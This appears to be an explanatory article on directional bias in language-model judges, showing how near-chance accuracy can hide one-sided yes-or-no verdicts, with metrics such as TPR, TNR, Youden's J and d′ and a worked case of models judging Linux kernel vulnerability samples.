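# Directional bias in language-model judgements: finding one-sided verdicts behind near-chance accuracy

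## What directional bias is and why accuracy can miss it

Researchers and companies now routinely use language models as judges. A program sends the model an item (a piece of code, a factual claim, another model's answer) and asks for a verdict, often just yes or no. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical use at AI developers, in which a judge counts how many of a model's responses break a policy or pass a task, and the developers use the counts in decisions about release. Directional bias is a judge's tendency to err towards one verdict more than the other. In a strong case, the judge gives the same verdict to nearly every item.

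The usual measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on a test set with known answers. If the test set has equal numbers of yes-items and no-items, a judge with an extreme directional bias scores about 50%, the same as random guessing. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) found this pattern in language models that looked for security flaws in Linux kernel code. Most scored near 50%, but one flagged almost every sample and another flagged almost none.

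### A test of 100 items

A hypothetical test consists of 100 functions from a program and the question "Does this function contain a security flaw?" Fifty of the functions have a flaw. These form the positive class, the items for which the correct answer is yes.

One judge always answers yes, one always answers no, and one decides by coin toss. The last column adds a judge that behaves more like real models, answering yes to 48 of the flawed functions and 46 of the sound ones.

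| | Always yes | Always no | Coin (on average) | Leans yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, answer yes (true positive) | 50 | 0 | 25 | 48 |
| Flawed, answer no (false negative) | 0 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Sound, answer yes (false positive) | 50 | 0 | 25 | 46 |
| Sound, answer no (true negative) | 0 | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% |

Psychologists call the four cells, in the order of the table, hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection (Cerracchio, Miletić and Forstmann, 2023, *Modelling decision-making biases*). The coin scores 50% only on average. It gets between 40 and 60 items right in about 96 runs out of 100, while the two fixed judges get exactly 50 right every time.

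Four rates summarise the cells. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive items that the judge answers yes to. It is 100% for the judge that always says yes, 0% for the one that always says no, 50% for the coin and 96% for the leaning judge. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative items that the judge answers no to. In the same order, it is 0%, 100%, 50% and 8%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative items that the judge answers yes to. When every item gets a verdict, FPR is 100% minus TNR, so the leaning judge has an FPR of 92%. The yes-rate is the share of all items that get a yes, which is 94% for the leaning judge.

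Prevalence, the share of positive items, is a property of the test set and not of the judge. It is 50% here. Accuracy depends on it:

accuracy = prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × TNR

If the set instead has 10 flawed functions and 90 sound ones, the same judges score differently. The judge that always answers no rises to 90%, the one that always answers yes drops to 10%, the leaning judge falls to about 17% and the coin stays at 50%. A lopsided test set can therefore give a one-sided judge high accuracy. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 samples, of which 8.3% were policy violations. The judge that caught 76% of the violations had an accuracy of 0.85, and the judge that caught 57% had 0.90. A judge that always answered "no violation" would have scored higher than both, at 0.917.

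### In what sense the errors offset

On a balanced set, the formula reduces to the plain average of TPR and TNR. The judge that always says yes does 50 points better than a coin flip on flawed functions and 50 points worse on sound ones, so its average is at chance. The gain and the loss offset each other only in that average. The judge still raises 50 false alarms, and somebody still has to read those sound functions looking for flaws.

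The coin's 25 misses and 25 false alarms cancel out in the total, so it flags about 50 items in a set that has 50 flawed ones. This match is luck, since the coin would also flag about 50 in a set that had none. The judge that always says yes flags all 100. Two judges with the same accuracy can thus give very different estimates of how common flaws are.

Real models produce such profiles. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, gave language models logic problems, half with a definite answer (true or false) and half whose correct answer was "unknown". With examples added to the prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo, by then an old OpenAI model, got 99.38% of the definite problems and 0.63% of the "unknown" problems right. With a suggested answer in the prompt, it got 0% and 100%. Its accuracy was 50.00% both times, so accuracy alone would not show that the model had gone from one extreme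 to the other.

A common remedy for unequal classes is balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. Collot and colleagues rightly recommend it for choosing between judges because, unlike ordinary accuracy, it does not change with the class mix. But because it averages the two rates, it also does not show which way a model's errors lean. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of whether a model should call an external tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

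*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two class accuracies instead of their mean. On the invented test, this detects one-sided judges well enough, since both fixed judges drop to 0% and the leaning judge to 8%, while the coin stays near 50%. But it doesn't show which class had the lower accuracy, which requires reporting both TPR and TNR.

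### Thresholds and missing verdicts

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, gives a simple picture of how a lean arises. An observer says yes when the evidence that a signal is present reaches a cut-off, called the criterion or threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* defines the criterion as "a level of sensory evidence sufficient for a positive response" and notes that observers can adjust it to the payoffs. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces more misses and more correct rejections.

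Suppose a judge gives each of the 100 functions a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and 40 of the flawed functions but only 10 of the sound ones score above 5. If the judge says yes to every score above a threshold of 5, it gets 80 items right. If the threshold is 0, it says yes to all 100 functions and its accuracy is 50%. A second judge that assigns scores at random and also has a threshold of 0 would have an identical column in the table, even though its scores carry no information about which functions have flaws and the first judge's scores carry a good deal. This is why Dong and colleagues object to a single accuracy figure for decisions to act. It mixes a failure to recognise the cases that call for action with a tendency not to act on the cases the model does recognise.

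The nearest thing a language model has to a decision threshold is the point where the probability it assigns to one answer word overtakes the probability of the other. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, recorded these probabilities while six open-weight models, each tested before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The strength of its preference still varied from text to text, which the verdicts alone would have hidden. That variation was not always useful, since several models preferred "AI" more strongly for the human texts.

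Some responses contain no usable verdict because the model declines, hedges or returns something the scoring program cannot read. These are abstentions, and coverage is the share of items that do get a verdict. Accuracy depends on how abstentions are scored. Suppose the judge that always says yes abstains on 10 flawed and 10 sound functions. Of its 80 verdicts, 40 are right, so its accuracy is 50%. If the evaluator counts abstentions as errors, as Zibaeirad and Vieira do in their main accuracy figure, accuracy drops to 40%, which is below chance, even though the verdicts are the same. TPR and FPR both fall to 80% and TNR stays at 0%, so FPR and TNR no longer add up to 100%. An accuracy well below 50% on a balanced set is therefore a reason to check coverage first.

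### Two meanings of "prior"

Papers on this subject often attribute a judge's one-sided verdicts to its "prior". The word has two meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In the behavioural sense, a prior is the verdict a judge tends towards before the item's content has any effect. Zibaeirad and Vieira use the word this way when they describe the "directional priors" of the models they tested. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also uses it this way when discussing a model's prior over answer labels, which earlier researchers estimated by giving the model an input with no content and recording which label it favoured.

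In probability theory, a prior is the probability someone assigns to a proposition before seeing the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. A reviewer who expects one function in ten to have a flaw starts from odds of 1 to 9.

Even an ideally rational judge can say that every function is flawed while expecting most of them to be sound. Suppose missing a flaw is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The judge then minimises expected harm by saying yes whenever the probability of a flaw exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If it learns nothing from the code and puts that probability at 10% for every function, it will say yes every time, even though it expects nine functions in ten to be sound.

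The consequences of errors are only one alternative explanation for directional bias. Cerracchio and colleagues include rewards, the repetition of earlier choices, and expectations about how often each answer is correct among the sources of response bias in experiments with people. A change in how people perceive the evidence can look the same as any of these. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that a changed threshold and a changed internal response shift an observer's answers in the same way, and that distinguishing them requires a direct measure of the internal state. Language models can also prefer a particular word. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they tend to answer "no" regardless of what "no" would imply, and such a preference is not an estimate of how often each answer is correct.

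A more direct test is to tell the model the true prevalence. If the lean were a belief about prevalence, this should shift its answers by an amount that Bayes' rule predicts. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Going from 20% to 80% raises the prior odds from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, a factor of 16, or 2.77 in natural log units. Before assistant training, the models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After it, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, and the size of the overshoot changed with the wording of the sentence.

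Laubrock treats 2.77 as a reference point, not a standard that every sensible judge must meet, and the comparison assumes that a model's answer probabilities express degrees of belief. So the result shows that an evaluator cannot infer an expectation about prevalence from these models' answers, but it does not prove that the models have none. It is safer to use "directional prior" only to describe behaviour, not beliefs.

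### Why "skeptical" needs a question

Zibaeirad and Vieira call a judge "paranoid" if it leans towards "vulnerable" and "skeptical" if it leans towards "safe". These labels are clear within their task, but in other tasks "skeptical" can describe the opposite leaning.

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, uses "skepticism" to describe models that reject valid causal claims. A model that doubts a claim answers no. *CausalT5k* (2026) reports that on a related test, one such model, Claude Haiku 3.5, rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), by contrast, language models check hardware designs for bugs, so a model that doubts a design answers "buggy", which amounts to yes.

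| Question put to the judge | Answer of a judge that doubts | Items that suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this causal claim valid? (Chang) | No | Valid claims |
| Does this design have a bug? (*RTLReviewBench*) | Yes, if it doubts the design | Correct designs |
| Is this code vulnerable? (Zibaeirad and Vieira) | No, if it doubts that there is a flaw | Vulnerable code |

The lower two rows concern nearly the same job, but doubt has opposite effects in them, because a judge that doubts a flaw exists is trusting the code. Rewording the question also flips the answer. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asks whether a program meets its requirement, so a reviewer that doubts the code answers "No" to correct programs, where the hardware reviewer would have answered "buggy".

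If the evaluator makes "sound" the positive class instead of "flawed", TPR and TNR swap, but accuracy stays the same. A report that a judge "has a TPR of 96%" or "is skeptical" is therefore incomplete without the proposition being judged. A complete description would be that the judge leans towards "this function has a flaw", or against "this causal claim is valid".

A vague label can also make a biased model look better than it is. *CausalT5k* notes that a model that says no too often can look safe. In bug-hunting, a model can look good by reporting bugs too often, because a reviewer that rejects most designs will also reject most of the buggy ones, whether or not it has found the bugs. *RTLReviewBench* had other models check the explanations behind 1,309 correct detections. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which were among the models that rejected too many designs, each lost eight or nine detections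 because the defect they described did not exist.

### What an evaluator has to find out

When accuracy is near 50%, an evaluator should first check which way the judge leans, which requires only TPR, TNR and the gap between them. The evaluator should then check whether the judge discriminates at all, that is, whether it says yes to positives more often than to negatives. In the invented test, the leaning judge says yes to 96% of positives and 92% of negatives. With 50 functions in each class, that is a difference of two functions, which could easily be due to chance.

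Near-chance accuracy can come from a judge that guesses at random or from one that always says yes. A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish them, but repeated runs on the same items can, because only the random judge's answers will vary.

If the answer is fixed, the next step is to find out what the judge favours. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a verdict on the proposition, a choice of word and a choice of the first or second option in the prompt. Reversing the question to "Is this function free of flaws?" partly separates these. If a judge that said yes to the original question says yes again, it is favouring the word, or perhaps the position, whereas a switch to no means it is favouring the verdict "flawed".

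Whether directional bias matters in use depends on prevalence and on how much harm each kind of error does, and a balanced test set provides neither. Correction is worth considering only after that, and the two judges with suspicion scores differ in whether it works. Raising the threshold from 0 to 5 increases accuracy from 50% to 80% for the judge with informative scores, but for the judge with random scores it replaces false alarms with misses and leaves accuracy at about 50%.

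## A worked case: models judging Linux kernel code

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a public code history, so anyone can look up the change that fixed a known security flaw and compare the code before and after it. Zibaeirad and Vieira built their test, CWE-Trace, from 417 such flaws. Each flaw supplies a vulnerable sample from before the fix and a patched sample from after it, for a total of 834. The samples cover 74 of the flaw types in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

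### The samples and the questions

Two reviewers went through 1,020 raw samples by hand. They removed changes unrelated to security, weakness types with only one example, and code that made no sense without files they could not reconstruct. When a fix spanned several functions, they kept them together in one sample.

One of the flaws, CVE-2024-41010, is a use-after-free, in which a program goes on using memory it has already released. One file declares a field as a true-or-false flag, although the kernel needs a count of remaining references. A function in another file sets the flag, and it looks correct to a reader who has not seen the declaration.

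The older part of the set has 628 samples, from flaws dated up to 2024. The other 206 come from flaws dated 2025.

Zibaeirad and Vieira tested eight unmodified models and 15 fine-tuned variants. Each model judged whether every code sample was vulnerable, first with no indication of what to look for, then with a prompt that named a weakness type, as in "Check for CWE-416 Use After Free". Patched samples came with a hint too, so a model that took the hint as evidence of a flaw would flag them wrongly. The prompts contained no worked examples (a "zero-shot" test), and the temperature was 0, so a model always picked its most probable next word.

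To describe the lean, they defined the Directional Failure Index (DFI):

DFI = TPR − TNR

Vulnerable code is the positive class here, so TPR is measured on the vulnerable samples and TNR on the patched ones. The index runs from −100 to +100 percentage points. A judge that flags everything scores +100, one that clears everything scores −100, and one that is equally accurate on both classes scores 0. For the published values, each rate is averaged over the two questions before TNR is subtracted from TPR.

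### Nearly equal accuracy, opposite errors

On the older samples, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 96.1% of the vulnerable code and 4.5% of the patched code without a hint, and 98.7% and 0.7% with one. Averaging the results with and without a hint gives 97.4% for vulnerable code and 2.6% for patched code, for a DFI of +94.8. The model's average accuracy was 50.0%.

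OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had the opposite bias and judged most of the code not vulnerable. Without a hint, it was right on 5.7% of the vulnerable code and 93.6% of the patched code. With a hint, it was right on 8.0% of the vulnerable code and 91.1% of the patched code. Across both conditions, its DFI was −85.5 and its average accuracy was 49.6%.

The older set has 314 vulnerable and 314 patched samples. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 missed about 12 flaws and raised about 300 false alarms, while GPT-4.1-mini caught about 18 flaws and cleared about 294 patched samples. They were right almost equally often, 316 and 312 times out of 628, but DeepSeek-R1 flagged 602 samples and GPT-4.1-mini at most 38. A reviewer of the flagged code would have to read nearly the whole set with DeepSeek-R1 but only a small part of it with GPT-4.1-mini.

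The other six models fall between these two. In the table, the two class rates are for the older samples without a hint. Overall accuracy averages both questions and both periods, and counts abstentions as errors.

| Model | Type, as listed in the study | Vulnerable, right | Patched, right | DFI, up to 2024 | DFI, 2025 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | General | 96.1% | 4.5% | +94.8 | +90.8 | 49.9% |
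| CodeLlama | Code | 75.9% | 21.2% | +67.8 | +55.3 | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Code | 84.4% | 16.6% | +43.0 | +27.2 | 50.9% |
| Mistral | General | 88.2% | 10.5% | +11.9 | −4.4 | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 1.6% | 36.6% | −26.9 | −14.1 | 11.9% |
| StarCoder2 | Code | 16.2% | 64.7% | −33.1 | −41.7 | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | General | 31.2% | 68.2% | −41.4 | −53.4 | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | General | 5.7% | 93.6% | −85.5 | −89.3 | 50.6% |

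The best overall score, CodeLlama's 52.1%, is hard to distinguish from luck. As a rough estimate, if eight judges flipped a coin for every answer, the best would score at least that high a little under half the time. The two scores far below 50% come from abstentions. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 36.9% of the older items. *From Lab to Reality* (2025), another evaluation of vulnerability detectors, reports results both for readable answers alone and with unreadable answers counted as failures.

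Naming the weakness type as a hint lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points across the eight models. CodeLlama's accuracy rose by 4.5 points, while Qwen3-4B's fell by 9.7.

Semgrep, a conventional tool that searches code for known bad patterns, also behaves this way. It caught one in 314 of the older flaws (0.3%), and its accuracy was 49.7%.

### What the 2025 samples show about memory

The training data of any recent model probably includes public vulnerabilities and their fixes, so a model could recall an answer instead of working it out. The 2025 samples guard against this because the study lists training cutoffs before 2025 for seven of the eight models. The researchers could only place the cutoff of the eighth, Qwen3-4B, between late 2024 and early 2025. On these samples, DeepSeek-R1 had a DFI of +90.8 and GPT-4.1-mini had a DFI of −89.3, almost the same as before. Memory of particular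 flaws therefore cannot explain the two strong leans.

Training could still cause the bias. A model could learn a habit of calling C code vulnerable, or safe, without memorising any of these samples. The comparison also does not rule out an advantage from memorisation. A model that gives nearly the same answer to every sample scores about 50% on both sets, whether or not it has seen the older one, so its accuracy would not drop on the newer set. The two sets also differ in more than date. The vulnerable samples average about 109 lines in the older set and 61 in the newer one, and the newer set covers only 19 weakness types.

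Zibaeirad and Vieira do make the stronger claim that contaminated data gave no measurable advantage, but they base it on the fine-tuned models. They compared results on flaws that appeared in the fine-tuning data with results on flaws that did not, and found no consistent benefit. To explain this, they estimate that 84% of the overlapping training samples carried no usable signal, but their own counts do not support that figure. Of 281 samples, they exclude 88 for wrong weakness labels and 49 because the training data never included the vulnerable function. Even if no sample falls into both groups, that is 137 samples, or 49%. The finding of no consistent benefit still stands, but the explanation for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

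### Does the type of model predict the lean?

In Zibaeirad and Vieira's table, the direction of a model's lean does not consistently follow its type. Their discussion associates the lean towards "safe" with general-purpose models, and the lean towards "vulnerable" with DeepSeek-R1 and models specialised in code. But they list DeepSeek-R1 as general-purpose, and it has the strongest lean towards "vulnerable" of all eight models. StarCoder2, which they list as a code model, leans towards "safe" in both periods. Mistral, a general-purpose model, has a small DFI only because it flagged most samples without a hint and cleared most of them with one.

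On the older set, two of three code models and three of five general-purpose models fit the rule, but one of those general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B, mostly did not answer, so an evaluator has to measure which way a model leans.

### How much depends on the surrounding code

The study covers one project in one language, C, and one style of prompt. Seven of its eight models have between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and the eighth is the small version of GPT-4.1. The training data for CodeLlama, the best scorer, ends around September 2022. Zibaeirad and Vieira state that worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, tools or agents might improve on these results, but their test does not show whether they would.

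An older study suggests that the test format can understate what models can do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, tested 13 models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. When a model saw only the function itself, accuracy was mostly between 50% and 55%. When the researchers added the functions that function calls and the relevant type declarations, the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, reached 67%.

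One example shows how missing code can produce a reasonable false alarm. OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged a patched function because a helper might return an empty pointer when memory runs out. The helper actually stops the program in that case, but the prompt did not include its code. A careful human reviewer with the same fragment could have made the same objection.

The 67% reflects other changes besides the added context. The prompt also named the weakness type and marked the lines to examine. The scoring changed too, because GPT-4o now checked each model's explanations. A correct "vulnerable" verdict counted only if the explanation identified the real flaw. If a model flagged patched code for an unrelated reason, the researchers told it to disregard that reason and try again, up to four times.

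These rules turn some hits into misses and remove some false alarms, and both changes push a judge's measured errors towards "safe". The best models in this test missed about half of the flaws, while nearly 80% of their "vulnerable" verdicts were right. These results are not evidence that large models lean towards "safe" and small ones towards "vulnerable".

Extra code helped little in CWE-Trace itself, as one would expect with models that flag nearly everything. On the older set, the unmodified models averaged 46.2% on samples that spanned several functions or files and 44.0% on single-function samples.

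### Newer models on matched pairs

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested several newer, much more capable models on pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix. They asked for each verdict three times and took the majority. Their largest comparison used 1,000 pairs. The class rates below follow from the pair results they report.

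| Model | Vulnerable, right | Patched, right | Accuracy | DFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 93% | 16% | 55% | +77 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 78% | 43% | 61% | +35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 71% | 45% | 58% | +26 |

All three do better than chance, and with 1,000 pairs luck is not a plausible explanation. But the gain is small, and all three are biased towards answering "vulnerable". GPT-5.2's bias is almost as strong as the small DeepSeek-R1's was on kernel code. On six sets of pairs, none of the study's seven commercially served models got both members of a pair right more than about 25% of the time.

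OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2 are biased in opposite directions. The two tests used different samples and prompts, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's newer models are more likely to flag code as faulty than its older ones.

The scores also do not establish an upper limit on what such models can do. Cichoń and Dmitruk used one prompt and showed the models isolated functions, although some flaws depend on how the rest of the program calls a function. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs. Most of the labels are based on the assumption that any code changed by a security fix was vulnerable before the fix.

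An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, can do more than read a fragment. Its harness is the software that supplies the tools and instructions. *MetaVul* (2026) describes an automatic search for better harnesses. The search was tested on pairs of vulnerable and patched versions of the same function, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and DeepSeek models. As the share of pairs with two correct verdicts rose, the agents generally raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flagging less code rather than from recognising the fix.

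### Agents that search for flaws

The results are much stronger when agents search real software and report what they find. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence published up to November 2026, concludes that agents can find and confirm real vulnerabilities without human intervention. The review has not yet been peer reviewed. Its strongest example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected partners. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6%. Anthropic published that figure, but the review rates the evidence as independently confirmed. The model also found flaws in code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years.

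Other agents have reached similar rates. Aikido Attack, a public commercial agent, reached 96% when an outside security firm checked its findings. An agent built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was right in 94.5% of its reports on one company's production code. Lbath and colleagues also cite estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity.

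These percentages measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, so they are not comparable with accuracy on a balanced set of pairs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are flawed, and a judge flags flawed and sound functions at the same rates as GPT-5.2 did on the pairs. It would flag 93 of the flawed functions and about 8,300 of the sound ones, so only about 1% of its reports would be correct. To reach 90% precision, an agent needs a far better judge, a way to discard false alarms, or both.

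An agent can run the program to look for what Lbath and colleagues call a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real, and can discard suspicions that lack one. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) supports the same explanation. It reports many false alarms from eight models that read source code, and concludes that a deterministic check is necessary to control them. The researchers' own method nevertheless found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including parts of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. The paper also argues for specialised security models, which may have influenced its judgement that general ones are unready.

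Public records are consistent with better detection but do not prove it. From July to October 2026, severe bugs at least ten years old were discovered at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025, both in the Linux kernel and in other software where the age of the bug is known. Few records name the tool used, so the share of these bugs found by agents is unknown.

The 52.1% from CWE-Trace is therefore not the limit of what AI systems can do in 2026. But an agent with high precision may still lean towards one verdict. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities an agent misses in real software. Without that number, nobody can calculate the true-positive rate or the DFI, which depends on it. An agent that reports only what it can prove could be right nine times out of ten and still miss most of the vulnerabilities in the code.

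## Measuring direction and discrimination separately

If a judge answers every item, two numbers describe its performance: the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). Discrimination is the difference between them, which statisticians call Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that answers yes at the same rate for positives and negatives, whether it answers yes always, never or at random.

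On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of TPR and the true-negative rate (TNR), and TNR is 1 − FPR. Therefore:

accuracy = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 = 1/2 + J/2

The directional index, δ, is TPR − TNR. The same substitution gives:

δ = TPR + FPR − 1

The yes-rate on a balanced set is the average of TPR and FPR, so δ also equals 2 × yes-rate − 1. The kernel-code study's Directional Failure Index (DFI) is δ in percentage points.

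Accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates, and δ only on their sum. On the older kernel samples, when given no hint, DeepSeek-R1 returned "yes" for 96.1% of the vulnerable code and 95.5% of the patched code. The difference gives a J of 0.6 points and an accuracy of 50.3%, while the sum gives a δ of +91.6 points.

An evaluator who knows that half the items are positive can use the yes-rate formula to compute δ without knowing the correct answer to any of them. So δ alone contains no information about skill.

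### The two diagonals

A plot with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis shows both measures at once. A judge that always says no is at the bottom left corner, and one that always says yes is at the top right. A perfect judge is at the top left.

The rising diagonal joins the two fixed judges. Every judge on it has a J of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, while δ goes from −1 at the bottom to +1 at the top. As Collot and colleagues point out, J is a judge's vertical distance from this line. The falling diagonal runs from the perfect judge to the bottom right corner, where a judge gets every item wrong. Judges on it all have a δ of 0 and differ only in J.

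DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini are both almost on the rising diagonal, near opposite ends. Their accuracies are nearly equal because accuracy does not change along that line.

On an unbalanced set, J and δ keep their meaning because each rate uses items of only one class, but the shortcuts fail. J corresponds to balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy, and the yes-rate no longer gives δ. For example, a perfect judge on a set with 10% positives has a yes-rate of 10%, so the shortcut would give a δ of −0.8 when the true value is 0.

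### How much room accuracy leaves for a lean

The miss rate is 1 − TPR, so δ is also the false-positive rate minus the miss rate. On a balanced set, the sum of those two error rates is twice the overall error rate. Neither can be negative, so their difference cannot be larger than their sum:

|δ| ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

At 95% accuracy, the magnitude of δ is at most 0.10. At 80% it is at most 0.40, and at 50% δ can take any value from −1 to +1. Below 50%, the limit falls again and equals 2 × accuracy. Accuracy is therefore least informative about direction when it is near chance. In the kernel-code study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1-mini both had an overall accuracy of 50.6%, but on the older samples their indices were −41.4 and −85.5.

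High accuracy limits the size of δ, but not how one-sided the errors are. For example, if a judge has 95% accuracy and a δ of +0.10, all its errors are false alarms.

### What each measure does to a count

Many evaluators use a judge to count something, such as the share of functions with a flaw. Collot and colleagues derive what the judge will report. If the true share is x, the reported share is:

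reported share = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

The reported difference in share between two programs is therefore J times the true difference. Collot and colleagues' better judge, which caught 76% of policy violations, had a J of 0.61, so a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 12. With DeepSeek-R1's J of 0.006, the same 20 points would appear as about a tenth of a point.

When half the items are positive, a judge reports a positive share of 1/2 + δ/2. A judge with a δ of 0 therefore gets the count right at that prevalence, even if it cannot tell positive items from negative ones. If J is close to zero, correcting the overall level of the count does not restore the differences between programs.

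### Sensitivity and criterion

J falls when a judge's threshold moves far to one side, even if the evidence behind the verdicts is as good as before. Signal detection theory offers a measure designed to correct for this.

The standard version of signal detection theory assumes that the evidence for "yes" follows a bell curve among negative items and another of the same width, centred further to the right, among positive items. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres.

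The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about +1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If the midpoint is at 0, the curves have their centres at +d′/2 and −d′/2, and the share of each curve above the threshold gives:

z(TPR) = d′/2 − c

z(FPR) = −d′/2 − c

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

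c = −[z(TPR) + z(FPR)] / 2

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out these and related formulas for psychologists. The sign of c is easy to misread because a negative c means that the judge says yes readily. So c and δ have opposite signs unless both are zero.

The table applies the formulas to the older kernel samples. J and δ are in percentage points.

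| Judge and question | TPR | FPR | J | δ | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no hint | 96.1% | 95.5% | +0.6 | +91.6 | +0.07 | −1.73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no hint | 5.7% | 6.4% | −0.7 | −87.9 | −0.06 | +1.55 |
| Mistral, no hint | 88.2% | 89.5% | −1.3 | +77.7 | −0.07 | −1.22 |
| Mistral, with hint | 20.1% | 26.1% | −6.0 | −53.8 | −0.20 | +0.74 |

GPT-4.1-mini gave no usable verdict on 1.7% of these samples, about 11 per question. The table counts each missing verdict as an error, so it becomes a "no" on vulnerable code and a "yes" on patched code. If all 11 were patched samples, the model actually flagged only about 3% of the patched code, and its d′ would be about +0.3. Its c would still be far above zero. A few missing verdicts can therefore reverse the sign of a small d′ without changing the conclusion that the model leans toward "no".

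Moving a judge's threshold can change J without changing d′. A judge with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at the midpoint returns yes for 84% of positives and 16% of negatives, so J is 68 points. If the threshold drops by two standard deviations, the judge returns yes for 99.9% of positives and 84% of negatives. J falls to 16 points and accuracy to 58%, although d′ is still 2.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a change of this kind. Five language models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements, and "reject" was the positive answer. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own checking and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. When the evidence did not name the restaurant, the models' pooled accuracy was 80% if the assistant gave no account of its checking and 70% if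 it gave the most elaborate one. J fell from 0.60 to 0.40, but d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The researchers attribute the whole loss of accuracy to a greater readiness to reject.

The models were clearly more ready to reject, since false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The evidence that their sensitivity stayed the same is weaker, because they caught nearly every bad recommendation with or without an account.

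### When a rate is 0% or 100%

The value of z is infinite at 0% and 100%. With the hint, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 102 of the 103 vulnerable 2025 kernel samples and all 103 patched ones, so neither d′ nor c has a finite value.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half an item to each of the four cells of the results table. For each class, this adds 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of items. Evaluators should apply the correction to every judge in a comparison, because correcting only the extreme ones would treat similar judges differently.

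For DeepSeek-R1, the corrected TPR is 102.5/104 and the corrected FPR is 103.5/104, which gives a c of −2.39 and a d′ of −0.40. But d′ differs from 0 only because the model failed to flag one sample. J, at −1 point, better shows how small the difference between the two rates is.

The correction also makes d′ depend on the size of the test. A judge that gets everything right has a d′ of about 3.7 with 15 items per class and 5.9 with 314. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the models rejected all 285 bad recommendations that came with the most elaborate account and unlabelled evidence. If they had rejected all of 2,850 with the same false-alarm rate, d′ would have been about 3.3 instead of 2.7. An evaluator who reports a d′ from rates this extreme should also report the counts and the correction.

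### What the formulas assume

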